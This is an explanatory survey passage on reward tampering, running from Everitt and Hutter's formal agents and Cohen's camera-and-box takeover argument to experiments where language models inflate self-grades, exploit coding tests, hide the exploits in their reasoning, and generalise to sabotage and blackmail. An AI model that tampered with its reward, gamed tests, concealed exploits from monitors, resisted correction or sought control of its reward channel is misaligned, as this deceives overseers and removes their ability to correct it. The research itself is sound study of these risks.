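The idea of an agent that scores outcomes with a function it holds is older than the gridworld. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argues that reinforcement learning in the real world can define only agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. He also describes the observation-utility maximizer, an agent that applies a utility function to its whole history of interaction.

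Designers can use the same formula to compute the reward they send an agent or to score outcomes within the agent's own planning. For example, the formula might count the diamonds a camera shows in the goal area. If a separate computer runs it and sends the result to the agent as reward, the agent predicts what the computer will send, and it can get a higher number by reprogramming the computer. If the formula is built into the agent's planning, the agent applies it to the camera images it predicts, so reprogramming a copy elsewhere doesn't raise its score. The two agents behave alike when neither can reach the computer, so tests under that condition can't distinguish them.

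Both agents can still interfere with the camera, just as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box although it had no reward signal to forge. Everitt and colleagues modeled this in another version of the grid, where the agent sees only the four squares to its upper right. Stepping on a certain tile sticks a small picture of a diamond on part of the lens, where it stays as the agent moves. After four visits, diamonds fill the view. A fifth picture would make all of them fall off, so the agent gets the most observed reward by stopping at four and going to the goal area, although it has delivered nothing. If the agent navigates with the same camera, the pictures block information it may need, which gives it some reason not to add them, but it loses that reason if the reward function has a separate camera.

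Since a history records actions as well as observations, a function over histories could account for the trick. Everitt and colleagues show that such a function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task. The function gives reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. For the grid with the camera, it would reward an agent that takes one step up, then steps to the right, then stops. They concede that designers who could write such a function might as well write the policy. Wyeth and Hutter's generalization of AIXI allows functions like this, along with summed reward and the count of diamonds on camera. Designers can therefore choose from more utility functions, but the generalization doesn't specify which one to use.

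### Utility computed from a model of the world

Hibbard narrows the choice by requiring that utility depend on what the agent believes about the world. He takes his own motives as a guide. When his dogs are out of sight, he judges how they are doing from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. A film on television changes what he sees but not this judgment, because he knows that films are make-believe.

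His agent works in two stages. From its history $h$ it first infers the most probable model of the environment, $q_0$. It then computes

$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

where each $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states, most of which the agent never observes directly. If a diamond in the goal area is worth 1 and its absence is worth 0, the sum is simply the probability that a diamond is there. An agent that has stuck a picture on its lens has that action in its history. Its model might then give only a 2 percent chance that a real diamond lies behind the picture, in which case the utility is 0.02, however clear the picture looks. Delivering a diamond would score far higher. The camera trick is now a poor plan by the agent's own measure.

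Hibbard supports this with two worked examples and says he has no proof for a broad class of agents. Everitt and colleagues argued in 2019 that such an agent would also gain nothing by tampering with its beliefs, because it rates a plan by its present beliefs about what the plan will bring about. If it considers a plan that will make its future self believe there are diamonds in the goal area, it predicts that the belief will be false and the area empty. It would want that belief only if it scored its predicted future states of mind. They compare belief tampering to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would let a person believe that the world is perfect.

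The 2021 revision adds that a function that takes beliefs as input depends on how the model encodes them. One model might record 90 percent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model records the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A function that still uses the first number would then reward the opposite of what it rewarded before. An agent with foresight therefore has a reason to protect its model from retraining, as well as a reason to protect its reward function.

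The designers have more to do here than on the grid, because the agent must learn its model and they can't refer to the model's variables in advance. Hibbard has them write specifications instead, such as a person's name, address, physical description and photographs, and the agent looks for structures in its model that match. Until the model is good enough, a separate training utility function guides the agent's actions. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. If the wrong thing matches, the agent has no way to notice. For example, if its specification of a diamond also fits cut glass, the agent will fill the goal area with glass and give the result a high score.

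### One rule, first a fault and then a remedy

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways for an agent to value a future in which it may have modified itself. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

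Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the step before, so that a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10. Suppose also that the agent expects a utility of 0.3 per step while it plays to win, and 0.05 once it no longer cares who wins. In the formal model, it can make a move and change its utility function in the same step.

A "hedonistic" agent scores each step with the function it will have after that step. It values replacing the function at 10 and keeping it at 3, so the agent replaces it. An "ignorant" agent uses its present function and assumes it will keep playing to win, so it values both options at 3. A "realistic" agent also uses its present function, but it predicts how its successor will play. Replacing the function brings 0.3 now and 0.05 at every later step, for a total of $0.3+0.9\times0.5=0.75$. This is less than 3, so the agent keeps the function. The ignorant and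 realistic agents correspond to the agents without and with foresight on the grid.

Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the initial utility function, "tacitly assuming" that it captures what people want. The realistic agent maximizes this measure, and they call its good performance "nearly tautological". Less trivially, they prove that every later version of the agent acts optimally by the initial function, even though the agent may rewrite itself at every step. Suppose an optimal agent adopted a successor that would act worse than the original after some observation. Because the agent's beliefs give every observation a probability above zero, this successor would have a strictly lower expected value than the original policy, so an optimal agent would not have adopted it. The same reasoning applies at each later step. The agent may still make harmless rewrites, such as switching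 to a faster program that makes the same moves.

Hibbard had proved the weaker result that some optimal policy leaves the utility function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues point out that this also holds for ignorant agents, since an agent that is indifferent between two options loses nothing by choosing the safe one. Their own theorem assumes that the agent knows which actions will change it. The theorem also doesn't cover interference with the agent's observations, so a realistic chess-playing agent might still alter the chessboard program to report victories.

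In 2016, Everitt and colleagues classed the ignorant value function as faulty because an agent using it may damage itself by accident. They said this flaw is typical of agents designed on the assumption that their actions can't affect their own workings. AIXI is designed on that assumption, whether it uses reward or any of Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues included the same disregard for later changes among the remedies for reward tampering. They described the current-function agent without foresight as weakly corrigible, meaning that it doesn't resist human correction, and said that the agent with foresight is not weakly corrigible.

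The rule had not become any better at maximizing anything, but the verdict that it was "faulty" was designer-relative and depended on how far the designers trusted the function they first wrote. In 2016 that function was correct by assumption, so changing it could only do harm. If the designers may have written the wrong function, a change may repair it. The 2021 revision therefore advises them to prefer foresight if protecting the function from accidents matters more, and to do without it if they need to be able to change the function.

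### Guarding the wrong function

Everitt and colleagues describe two drawbacks of the realistic agent besides its resistance to correction. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it will have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. If its designers make it explore in ways that lower its expected utility, it may remove the exploration. Either change raises its expected utility under the function it currently holds.

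The 2021 grid, where the function starts by rewarding rocks, lets one put numbers on this. With one diamond and three rocks again, the agents end up as follows:

| Agent | Behavior | Observed reward per step | Score by the designers' function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both parameters to +1 and brings everything | 4 | −2 |
| Current function, with foresight | Avoids the user and brings the rocks | 3 | −3 |
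| Current function, without foresight | Passes the user and brings the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent with foresight never touches a parameter tile and does as well as it could by the function it holds, but it serves the designers worse than the agent without foresight, which tampers. The agent without foresight gives the designers everything they wanted, so its designer-relative shortfall is 0. By the function it started with, however, the diamond is worth −1 and three rocks would have been worth 3, so its shortfall by that function is 4.

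It also owes its success to the layout, because the user's tile lies directly in its path and it has no reason to go around. If the tile were in a far corner, this agent would fetch the rocks as well. None of the three agents has a reason to seek out the user, because none treats its function the way value reinforcement learning treats the reward signal, as a possibly mistaken account of what the designers want.

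## Agents that treat reward as evidence about something else

In value reinforcement learning, the agent tries to satisfy a utility function that it doesn't know at the start, and it treats the reward it receives as evidence about that function. Everitt and Hutter proposed the idea in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. They show that treating reward as evidence isn't enough to prevent tampering, even though forged reward gives the agent no information about the real utility function, and they add a constraint on the agent's actions.

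### The judge and the sensor

The agent works for a principal, a person or program with a utility function $u^*$ over states of the world. In the paper's chess example, the principal is a judge. The agent takes a single action, which leads to a state $s$, and the judge issues an inner reward $\check r$ of 1 if the agent has won, −1 if it has lost and 0 otherwise. This passes through the agent's sensor, and the agent receives the result:

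$$\check r=u^*(s),\qquad r=d_s(\check r)$$

The self-delusion function $d_s$ describes the sensor's condition in state $s$. An intact sensor passes on the judge's verdict, but one the agent has reprogrammed might return 1 whatever the verdict. The inner reward is the true reward, and $r$ is the observed reward.

The agent uses one set of beliefs, $B$, to predict what will happen, including what the sensor will read, and another, $C$, to judge how likely each candidate utility function is to be the principal's. $C(r\mid s)$ is the combined probability of the candidates that assign state $s$ the value $r$. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, $B(1\mid s)$ is close to 1, but $C(1\mid s)$ is only the probability that the principal counts $s$ as a win.

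The agent values an action by predicting the resulting state and reward, updating its beliefs about the utility function, and scoring the state by the updated beliefs:

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$$

After it receives $r$ in state $s$, the agent keeps only the candidates for which $u(s)=r$. The average of $u(s)$ over these candidates is therefore $r$, so $V(a)$ is the expected observed reward. Without a further constraint, this agent has the same reason to tamper as an ordinary reward maximizer.

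### Losing at chess on purpose

Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with an agent that can either keep a chess game level or lose it, and can also set its sensor however it likes. The agent considers two utility functions, $u_1$ and $u_2$. Both assign 0 to a level game, but $u_1$, the true one, assigns −1 to a loss, while $u_2$ assigns 1. The agent gives $u_1$ a probability of 2/3.

Suppose the agent loses the game and fixes its sensor at 1. Only $u_2$ gives a lost game the value 1, so the agent concludes that the judge wanted it to lose. This plan has value 1 and a level game has value 0, so the agent loses on purpose.

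The constraint allows an action only if, in every state $s$ it might lead to and for every reward $r$,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

The agent can choose a plan only if it believes its sensor is exactly as likely to show each reward as the principal is to give that reward. This constraint rules out losing with the sensor fixed at 1, because the agent is certain it would see 1 but believes there is only a 1/3 chance that the principal values a loss at 1.

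| Plan | Value $V$ to the agent | Allowed? | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the game level, sensor intact | 0 | Yes | 0 |
| Lose, sensor intact | −1/3 | Yes | −1 |
| Lose, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | No | −1 |

Among the allowed plans, the agent prefers to keep the game level, as does the judge. The agent's designers don't need to list the actions that count as tampering, because the constraint compares only the agent's beliefs.

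### What the constraint guarantees

For any allowed action, $B(r\mid s)$ can replace $C(r\mid s)$ in Bayes' rule, and the two cancel:

$$C(u)\sum_r \frac{B(r\mid s)}{C(r\mid s)}\,C(r\mid s,u)=C(u)$$

The agent therefore expects its beliefs about the utility function to stay the same on average, but it can still learn from the reward it actually receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. A person learns nothing about whether there is milk by deciding to look, but does learn from seeing it. Tampering would be like holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes while looking.

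With this result, the value of an allowed action becomes

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The formula no longer includes observed reward. The agent scores states using its current beliefs about the utility function, so it can't raise the score by changing those beliefs.

The algebra follows from the constraint alone, but the constraint is useful only under further assumptions. The agent must have at least one allowed action. The two sets of beliefs must also agree wherever the sensor is intact, or the constraint could forbid actions that leave it intact. To make them agree, designers might find a few states in which they are sure the sensor works and derive $C$ from the agent's reward predictions there. Everitt and Hutter tried this in a simulation with ten candidate utility functions and seven reward levels, where two well-chosen states were enough. The agent could pick any of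 five situations and four sensor settings. An ordinary reward maximizer always picked the setting that fixed its reward at the maximum of 3. Under most parameter settings, the constraint allowed only actions that left the sensor intact.

The designers' knowledge of safe states is essential here, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards. Everitt and Hutter also assume that the sensor fails only if the agent deliberately interferes with it. If it could fail by accident, the agent might learn the wrong utility function without tampering.

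Some false sensors pass the test. In a level game, the agent expects a reward of 0 under either utility function, so it may fix its sensor at 0. Everitt and Hutter say that the agent may also use this setting, or one that swaps 1 and −1, in a lost game, but their definition rules out both. The fixed sensor fails because neither utility function gives a loss the value 0, and the swapped sensor fails because it would show 1 with a probability of 2/3 instead of 1/3.

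A larger limitation is that the agent acts only once. Its reward arrives after it has acted, so it can't use what it learns from the reward. Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions as an open problem. In an obvious extension, the agent would score the future by its current beliefs at every step, but this would give it the same reason to stop itself from learning as the realistic chess-playing agent had.

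### A number on a box

The constrained agent starts with a distinction between the principal's utility and the reward signal. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealized agent that has to work out for itself what its reward depends on. They conclude that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", meaning that it can never tell the reward apart from what the reward was supposed to be about.

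Cohen and Hutter describe their main example in an article for The Decoder. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera reads. The box is always right, so the example sets aside the difficulty of measuring how good the world is.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has experienced. The distant hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the near hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, these numbers have always been the same.

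More ordinary feedback has the same ambiguity. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of an AI system that receives a negative reward for lying. The same rewards are also consistent with a negative reward for getting caught lying, and the two hypotheses differ only on undetected lies.

Cohen discusses the argument's six assumptions in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The first is that the agent must form hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. He imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well in the later rounds of a game, it has to use the first few to guess what earns points and test its guesses.

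The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes working out when information is worth gathering. Cohen says he has designed an agent that violates this assumption, but he expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy it.

Whether the agent takes the near hypothesis seriously depends on its task. Cohen assumes that the agent doesn't start out considering the distant hypothesis vastly more plausible, and he thinks this assumption would not hold for a chess program. The distant hypothesis, that winning earns reward, is much simpler than the near hypothesis, that a computer on Earth simulates a chess game and decides who has won. An agent that already needs to understand cameras and computers for its work can add the near hypothesis with little extra complexity.

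### The piece of paper

Cohen's fourth assumption is that the agent can test the hypotheses without giving up much reward. For example, it could write a number on a piece of paper and hold it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1, the distant hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the near hypothesis predicts 1. The camera records the number on the paper, so the agent receives 1, which refutes the distant hypothesis.

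Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how plausible the near hypothesis is and how long the agent will go on acting. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by honest work, and the test costs it at most one step's reward. Let $p$ be its probability for the near hypothesis. If that hypothesis is right, the agent can keep the paper in place and gain an extra 0.4 on each of the $n$ steps that follow. The test is then certainly worth its cost if

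$$0.4\,p\,n>0.6,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n>\frac{1.5}{p}$$

At $p=0.5$, more than three further steps are enough. At $p=0.01$, the agent needs more than 150, and at one in a billion, more than 1.5 billion. This is why a strong enough initial bias would prevent the experiment, and why a short-sighted agent might not run it.

The calculation leaves out the people who would switch the agent off if they saw the paper. Cohen's two remaining assumptions deal with them. One is that an agent with enough possible actions could probably gain lasting control of the process that supplies its reward, which he thinks would mean taking over the world. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat less capable opponents at any game it could win. In their article, Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and people, so it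 would compete with humanity for all the usable energy on Earth.

These last two assumptions affect how dangerous the agent would be. They aren't needed for the experiment to favor the near hypothesis.

### Why more data doesn't help the distant hypothesis

An agent can refute only one of the two hypotheses by experiment. It can change what the camera sees without changing the box, and its reward will follow the camera. It can't make its reward follow the box while the camera sees something else, because the box affects reward only through the camera. Cohen and colleagues consider the conclusion that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the designers, and write that "no observation can refute that".

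After the camera captures an image, software reads it and sends a number down a wire. If the agent tampered with the wire, it could refute the hypothesis about the camera and adopt one about a later step. No experiment can refute the hypothesis that reward equals whatever number finally reaches the agent's decision rule.

One of the interviewers suggested that the designers hold up the paper themselves during training and tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen answered that they would need a signal for this, such as a button. The agent could then believe that reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button, which fits the new data just as well. Such exceptions might make the near hypothesis so complicated that the agent would ignore it, even though the data wouldn't refute it. Cohen would like researchers to study whether this could work.

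### What the critics reject

The main dispute is whether advanced agents would pursue reward at all. In the Hear This Idea interview, a host raises the argument of Alex Turner's post "Reward is not the optimization target". On this view, training with reward is like breeding dogs. A breeder who keeps the best performer from each litter may end up with dogs that do the task very well, but the dogs need not know or care about the selection.

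Cohen defended the paper in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. A commenter on the essay accepts that an advanced agent could form the near hypothesis but doubts that it would act on it. The commenter compares the agent to a monk who realizes that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation but declines to try them because they would redirect his goals. The commenter also says that the catastrophic conclusion doesn't seem to follow from the six assumptions alone.

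Cohen replies that an agent's motive for pursuing reward doesn't matter. If an agent uses its score to learn what counts as success and then pursues success, it is deliberately optimizing reward. This answers a critic who imagines an agent that wants points because it is competitive, but not the example of the monk, who isn't pursuing the reward.

In the essay, Cohen argues that an agent couldn't collect reward extremely well in many different settings without trying to. The series of unfamiliar video games supports this for tasks where the agent has to discover the goal. He adds that an agent that had found trying to collect reward effective there would consider it elsewhere, and would find that it works there too. This step is less secure because it depends on what training produces. For example, the monk could work out the rules of a new game from its score and still refuse the drug.

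Even if the critics are right, an agent might still tamper with its reward channel. Turner's post quotes Quintin Pope, who thinks an AI would probably want control of the button that delivers its reward, if only to stop people from using it to change the AI's values. The designers might still lose control of the button, but an agent protecting its existing goals would have no particular reason to keep pressing it.

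In the essay, Cohen estimates how often each of his assumptions would fail among extremely advanced agents whose developers didn't try to avoid those assumptions. He deliberately chose optimistic figures, so they overstate how likely he thinks the assumptions are to fail.

| Assumption | Share of agents for which it fails | Cohen's probability that it fails for at least that share |
|---|---|---|
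| Forms hypotheses at least as well as people | 5% | 10% |
| Plans rationally under uncertainty | 40% | 40% |
| Has no overwhelming bias toward the distant hypothesis | 35% | 25% |
| Can test the hypotheses cheaply | 30% | 30% |
| Could gain control of its reward | 10% | 15% |
| Beats less capable opponents | 1% | 5% |

The shares differ from row to row, so the probabilities can't be compared directly. But they show that he allows for many agents that don't plan rationally or can't easily test, and for very few that would lose a winnable contest to people.

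### Whether the near reading is a mistake

The designers want the agent to improve the world, but the agent concludes that its reward depends on what the camera sees. This conclusion predicts the reward correctly, because when the agent held up a piece of paper, it received the number written on it. It would have predicted the wrong reward if it had still believed that its reward followed the box.

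The designers object that they meant the number as a report about the world. An agent that maximizes observed reward can know this and still hold up the paper, because its rule doesn't refer to what the designers meant. The robot in the shower could likewise know about the short circuit and stay there.

Putting the paper in front of the camera is a mistake for an agent whose objective is the state of the world. Suppose that while the paper is in place, nobody does any useful work, and the number on the box falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The agent that maximizes reward receives 1, so its agent-relative shortfall is 0. An agent built to raise the number on the box would fall 0.4 short by its own objective if it did the same thing. This second agent would be right to conclude from the experiment that its reward follows the camera, but wrong to infer that it should raise the camera's number. The experiment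 gives it a reason to distrust any reading taken with paper in front of the lens.

The chess player that loses on purpose makes a mistake of this kind, even though it behaves exactly like a reward maximizer. Under its beliefs $B$, the sensor will read 1 whatever the judge decides, so the reading carries no information about the judge. But the player treats the 1 as the judge's verdict and becomes certain of $u_2$. If it had used what it knew about the sensor, it would have kept its probability for $u_2$ at 1/3 and valued the plan at −1/3. An ordinary reward maximizer that lost the same way would not have made this error, because it wouldn't have concluded anything about what the judge wanted.

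Everitt and Hutter build this faulty inference into the agent because the inner reward is hidden and they fear it would usually be too hard to specify how each state of the world distorts the signal. The constraint then stops the agent from taking actions where the inference would mislead it. So an agent whose definition calls reward "evidence" treats it as evidence only if it also takes into account how the evidence came about.

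In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes treating reward signals in general as information about what is valuable to an agent, not as the value itself. A hidden parameter determines the agent's basic value, which de Font Reaulx defines by its role in regulating motivation. A misleading signal can give such an agent a false belief about the hidden parameter, and so about its own goal. Under AIXI's rule, the signal can't mislead the agent in this way, because there is no value beyond the reward itself.

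It may be hard to tell which kind of agent one has. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, define misalignment as the expected difference between the agent's utility and the designer's, with both on a common scale. The expectation is over the histories that the agent's actual behavior will produce. If the agent never gets a chance to separate the camera from the box, the difference is zero whichever number it is trying to raise. If it will eventually find a piece of paper, the difference may be large from the start, but its record until then will look the same.

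## Language models given influence over their own reward

AIXI maximizes reward because Hutter wrote reward into its decision rule, and the agents on the grid likewise maximize whatever their formulas contain. A language model has no such formula. It is a neural network whose billions of numerical weights determine the text it produces. Developers first adjust the weights so that the network predicts human writing, then often adjust them further by reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the training algorithm uses reward to calculate how to change the weights, and the network may never receive the reward as an input. Researchers have to determine empirically what such a network ends up pursuing.

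### What reward does to a network

REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms of this kind, changes the weights $\theta$ after each output $x$ by the rule

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x\mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the prompt, $\pi_\theta(x\mid s)$ is the probability that the network produces $x$ in response, $r$ is the reward, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. The baseline $b$ is typically a running average of recent rewards. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction that makes $x$ more likely. An output that earns more than the baseline becomes more likely after similar prompts, and one that earns less becomes less likely, whether or not the network represents reward.

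Turner's 2022 argument that trained agents generally don't pursue reward rests on this mechanism. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash and cans as it does this, so the updates strengthen the computations that got the trash into the can. The robot might later learn what the button does. Turner saw no reason for it to press the button even then, because training had never reinforced decisions made for the sake of the button, and because pressing it would make the robot care less about trash.

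Training selects for high reward, but Turner argued that it selects equally for anything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, the same training favors seeking reward, the goal and red things. He also dismissed theorems that certain algorithms converge on the reward-maximizing policy, because the theorems assume that the agent tries every action often enough, including ruinous ones. He accepted that AIXI would seize its reward channel, but denied that trained systems approach AIXI as they improve.

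His argument covered model-free algorithms such as REINFORCE, which adjust behavior without building a model of the world. Critics reply that a model-free algorithm can still produce a network that works out for itself how to get reward. In a simple example, a network chooses between two levers, where the left one gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives none. A network with no memory learns to pull the left lever, and if someone swaps the rewards, it keeps pulling left until further training changes its weights. A second network has a record of its past rewards and is trained through many swaps. After the next swap, it might pull the wrong lever five times and then switch, even though its weights stay fixed. REINFORCE could have trained both networks, so the algorithm alone doesn't determine whether a network pursues reward.

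Turner has since conceded that training could reinforce reasoning about reward from the start, because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that would reliably choose getting reward over doing the task if it could have only one.

AIXI's agent-relative shortfall is by definition a shortfall in observed reward. Researchers can calculate how much reward a trained network forgoes, but that figure measures how well the training worked. It is an agent-relative shortfall only if the network's objective is reward.

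### A model that grades its own work

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Demitri Africa and Hans Ethan Ting gave language models direct control of their reward. The model answered a question and then graded its own answer between 0 and 1, and that grade was the reward.

They first state when controlling the reward channel is better than doing the task. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\gamma<1$ be the factor by which each later step counts for less. Suppose that some manipulating action always brings an expected reward of 1, that no task action brings more than $r_{\text{task}}<1$, and that the manipulating action is available in every state. Manipulating forever is then worth

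$$1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

which is the most any policy can earn. An agent that starts with a task action gets at most $r_{\text{task}}$ now and at most the maximum from the next step on:

$$r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The first value exceeds this by at least $1-r_{\text{task}}$, which is positive. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $r_{\text{task}}=0.6$, manipulation is worth 10, and starting with the task is worth at most 9.6. The third assumption rules out cases like Hutter's robot, where manipulation makes the agent lose its later reward.

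In the self-grading set-up, an action has two parts, the answer and the grade. A good summary graded 1 and a page of nonsense graded 1 earn the same reward, so the result favors high grades without favoring bad answers. An agent that maximized reward could still do the task well, as long as it also gave itself full marks.

Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative, to solve single-digit arithmetic problems, and to summarize news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the Control condition, the model did not grade itself, and its reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In the Honest condition, it graded itself, but the reward still came from the external measure. In the Selfgrade condition, the model's own grade was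 the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 in the Selfgrade condition while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, both were about 0.20. The gap between average grade and average accuracy was larger on summaries than on any other task, at about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition. On film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 when grades counted and close to zero or negative when they didn't. Mistral also inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75 percent of the answers right, which fits the point that a model can give itself full marks and also answer well.

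The 0.55 gap shows that a model can overrate its summaries even when doing so doesn't increase its reward. Some of that gap may come from the external measure, ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary and so gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words. The further 0.37 in the Selfgrade condition is better evidence for the effect of reward, because both conditions used the same measure.

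### Pursuing reward or having high grades reinforced

The Honest and Selfgrade conditions also used the same prompt, which did not indicate whether the model's grade would affect its reward. A difference between the conditions could therefore arise only as training changed the weights. This design lets Africa and Ting attribute the extra inflation to the link between grade and reward, but it also makes it hard to say that the models inflated their grades in order to get reward.

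REINFORCE would inflate the grades without any such motive. Suppose a model grades its answers 0.9 half the time and 0.5 the other half, regardless of their quality. The baseline settles near 0.7, so a grade of 0.9 has an advantage of 0.2 and becomes more likely, while a grade of 0.5 becomes less likely. Repeated updates raise the average grade. Each update changes the probabilities of the answer and the grade together, so it also reinforces whichever answers happened to get high grades, and answers can get worse because nothing rewards accuracy.

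Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks make the certain payoff from manipulation more attractive to the model. Reinforcement is a simpler explanation, since the models already graded their summaries generously and training needed to change their behavior less.

The results therefore show that training selected for inflated grades, but they neither establish nor rule out that the model was maximizing reward. One could test this by freezing the weights and telling the trained model that low grades now earn more reward. A model that pursued reward and believed the message would lower its grades, whereas one with a reinforced habit of giving high grades might not. However, a model might also lower its grades because it took the message as an instruction. The experiment also never offered Turner's choice between reward without the task and the task without reward, because a model could always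 do the task and get the reward.

### One exploit under five instructions

The self-grading prompt didn't say what the models' designers wanted from the grades. In other experiments, the prompt states the designers' wishes, and only that statement varies. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) used five versions of a prompt from a 2025 Anthropic study led by Monte MacDiarmid. Every version describes the same three ways to make a programming test report a pass without solving the problem. These methods interfere with the checking itself, so they are closer to reward tampering than to reward gaming, though both studies call them reward hacks.

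The first version asks the model to exploit the tests whenever it can to help the developers find weaknesses, and calls this "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". The second says that the only goal is to pass the grading script. The third adds no instruction. The fourth calls the exploits undesirable and tells the model to solve problems normally. The fifth says that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use the exploits.

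Hu and colleagues trained four openly available models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 hard programming problems. Under all five instructions, the reward was 4 points for passing the tests with a complete block of written reasoning, plus up to 1 point for the format. A stricter checker, on which the exploits didn't work, ran separately and didn't affect the reward.

Under every instruction, the pass rate on the ordinary tests rose during training while the pass rate on the strict checker stayed near zero, so almost all passing programs were exploits. The two prohibitions delayed the exploits and made them somewhat less common but didn't stop them. Complying usually meant earning less reward, because the models could solve almost none of these problems without an exploit. A compliant program that failed earned at most 1 point, while an exploit could earn 5.

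The instruction had a much larger effect on what the models wrote before their code. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the reasoning behind each exploit openly described it, left it out, or presented it as legitimate. The table gives the percentage of exploits that the reasoning openly described.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
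| Asks for exploits | 98.0 | 98.7 | 91.0 | 99.3 |
| Passing is the only goal | 99.0 | 98.6 | 97.7 | 99.9 |
| None | 2.0 | 97.7 | 20.3 | 100.0 |
| Forbids exploits | 0.7 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 88.6 |
| Forbids them as misaligned | 1.0 | 1.7 | 59.3 | 89.9 |

Under the last instruction, the smaller Qwen model presented 61 percent of its exploits as legitimate. It still identified them as reward hacks in multiple-choice questions, but when Hu and colleagues asked about its own use of them, it tended to describe them as safeguards against reward hacking. The untrained model already did this to some extent, and training strengthened the tendency.

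The reward didn't depend on the content of the reasoning, so an agent that cared only about reward would have had no direct reason to hide the exploit. Selection may explain the pattern. Under a prohibition, reasoning that mentions the exploit may tend to lead to code that avoids it and fails the tests. Reasoning that never mentions the exploit, followed by code that uses it, earns the full reward and becomes more likely.

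Models can also pick up an exploit without any change to their weights. Hu and colleagues gave other models ten passing programs written for different problems by an agent that had learned to exploit the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 then used exploits in 85 percent of its programs, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent. In a version with feedback, GPT-5.5 received the test errors when its first program failed, and it went on to use an exploit in about 25 percent of those cases, though this figure varied widely between runs. Like the network that switches levers, GPT-5.5 changed its behavior in response to results while its weights stayed fixed. It may have been trying to pass the tests or copying examples that had passed, and neither is the same as seeking reward.

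### What permission changes

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic mainly studied how models behave after learning to exploit their tests. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned this on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals in other settings. This spread of bad behavior from a narrow task is called emergent misalignment. When the training prompt described the exploits as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still used them but didn't develop the wider misalignment.

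Jose and Stastny repeated the comparison on Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 programming problems whose test cases they had made incorrect, so that a correct program would fail. Models with and without the permission learned to use exploits in nearly every attempt. They then scored each model from 0 to 1 on ten measures of misalignment, including whether it would frame a colleague or use blackmail to prevent monitoring. Without permission, the five training runs had average scores between 0.25 and 0.36. With permission, scores were close to those of models that had never learned the exploits.

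They also tried to give the model the same message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model came to express this view and defend it in debate. Yet after it learned to use the exploits, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. A model can therefore profess a belief about what developers want without that belief affecting its behavior as an instruction in the prompt would.

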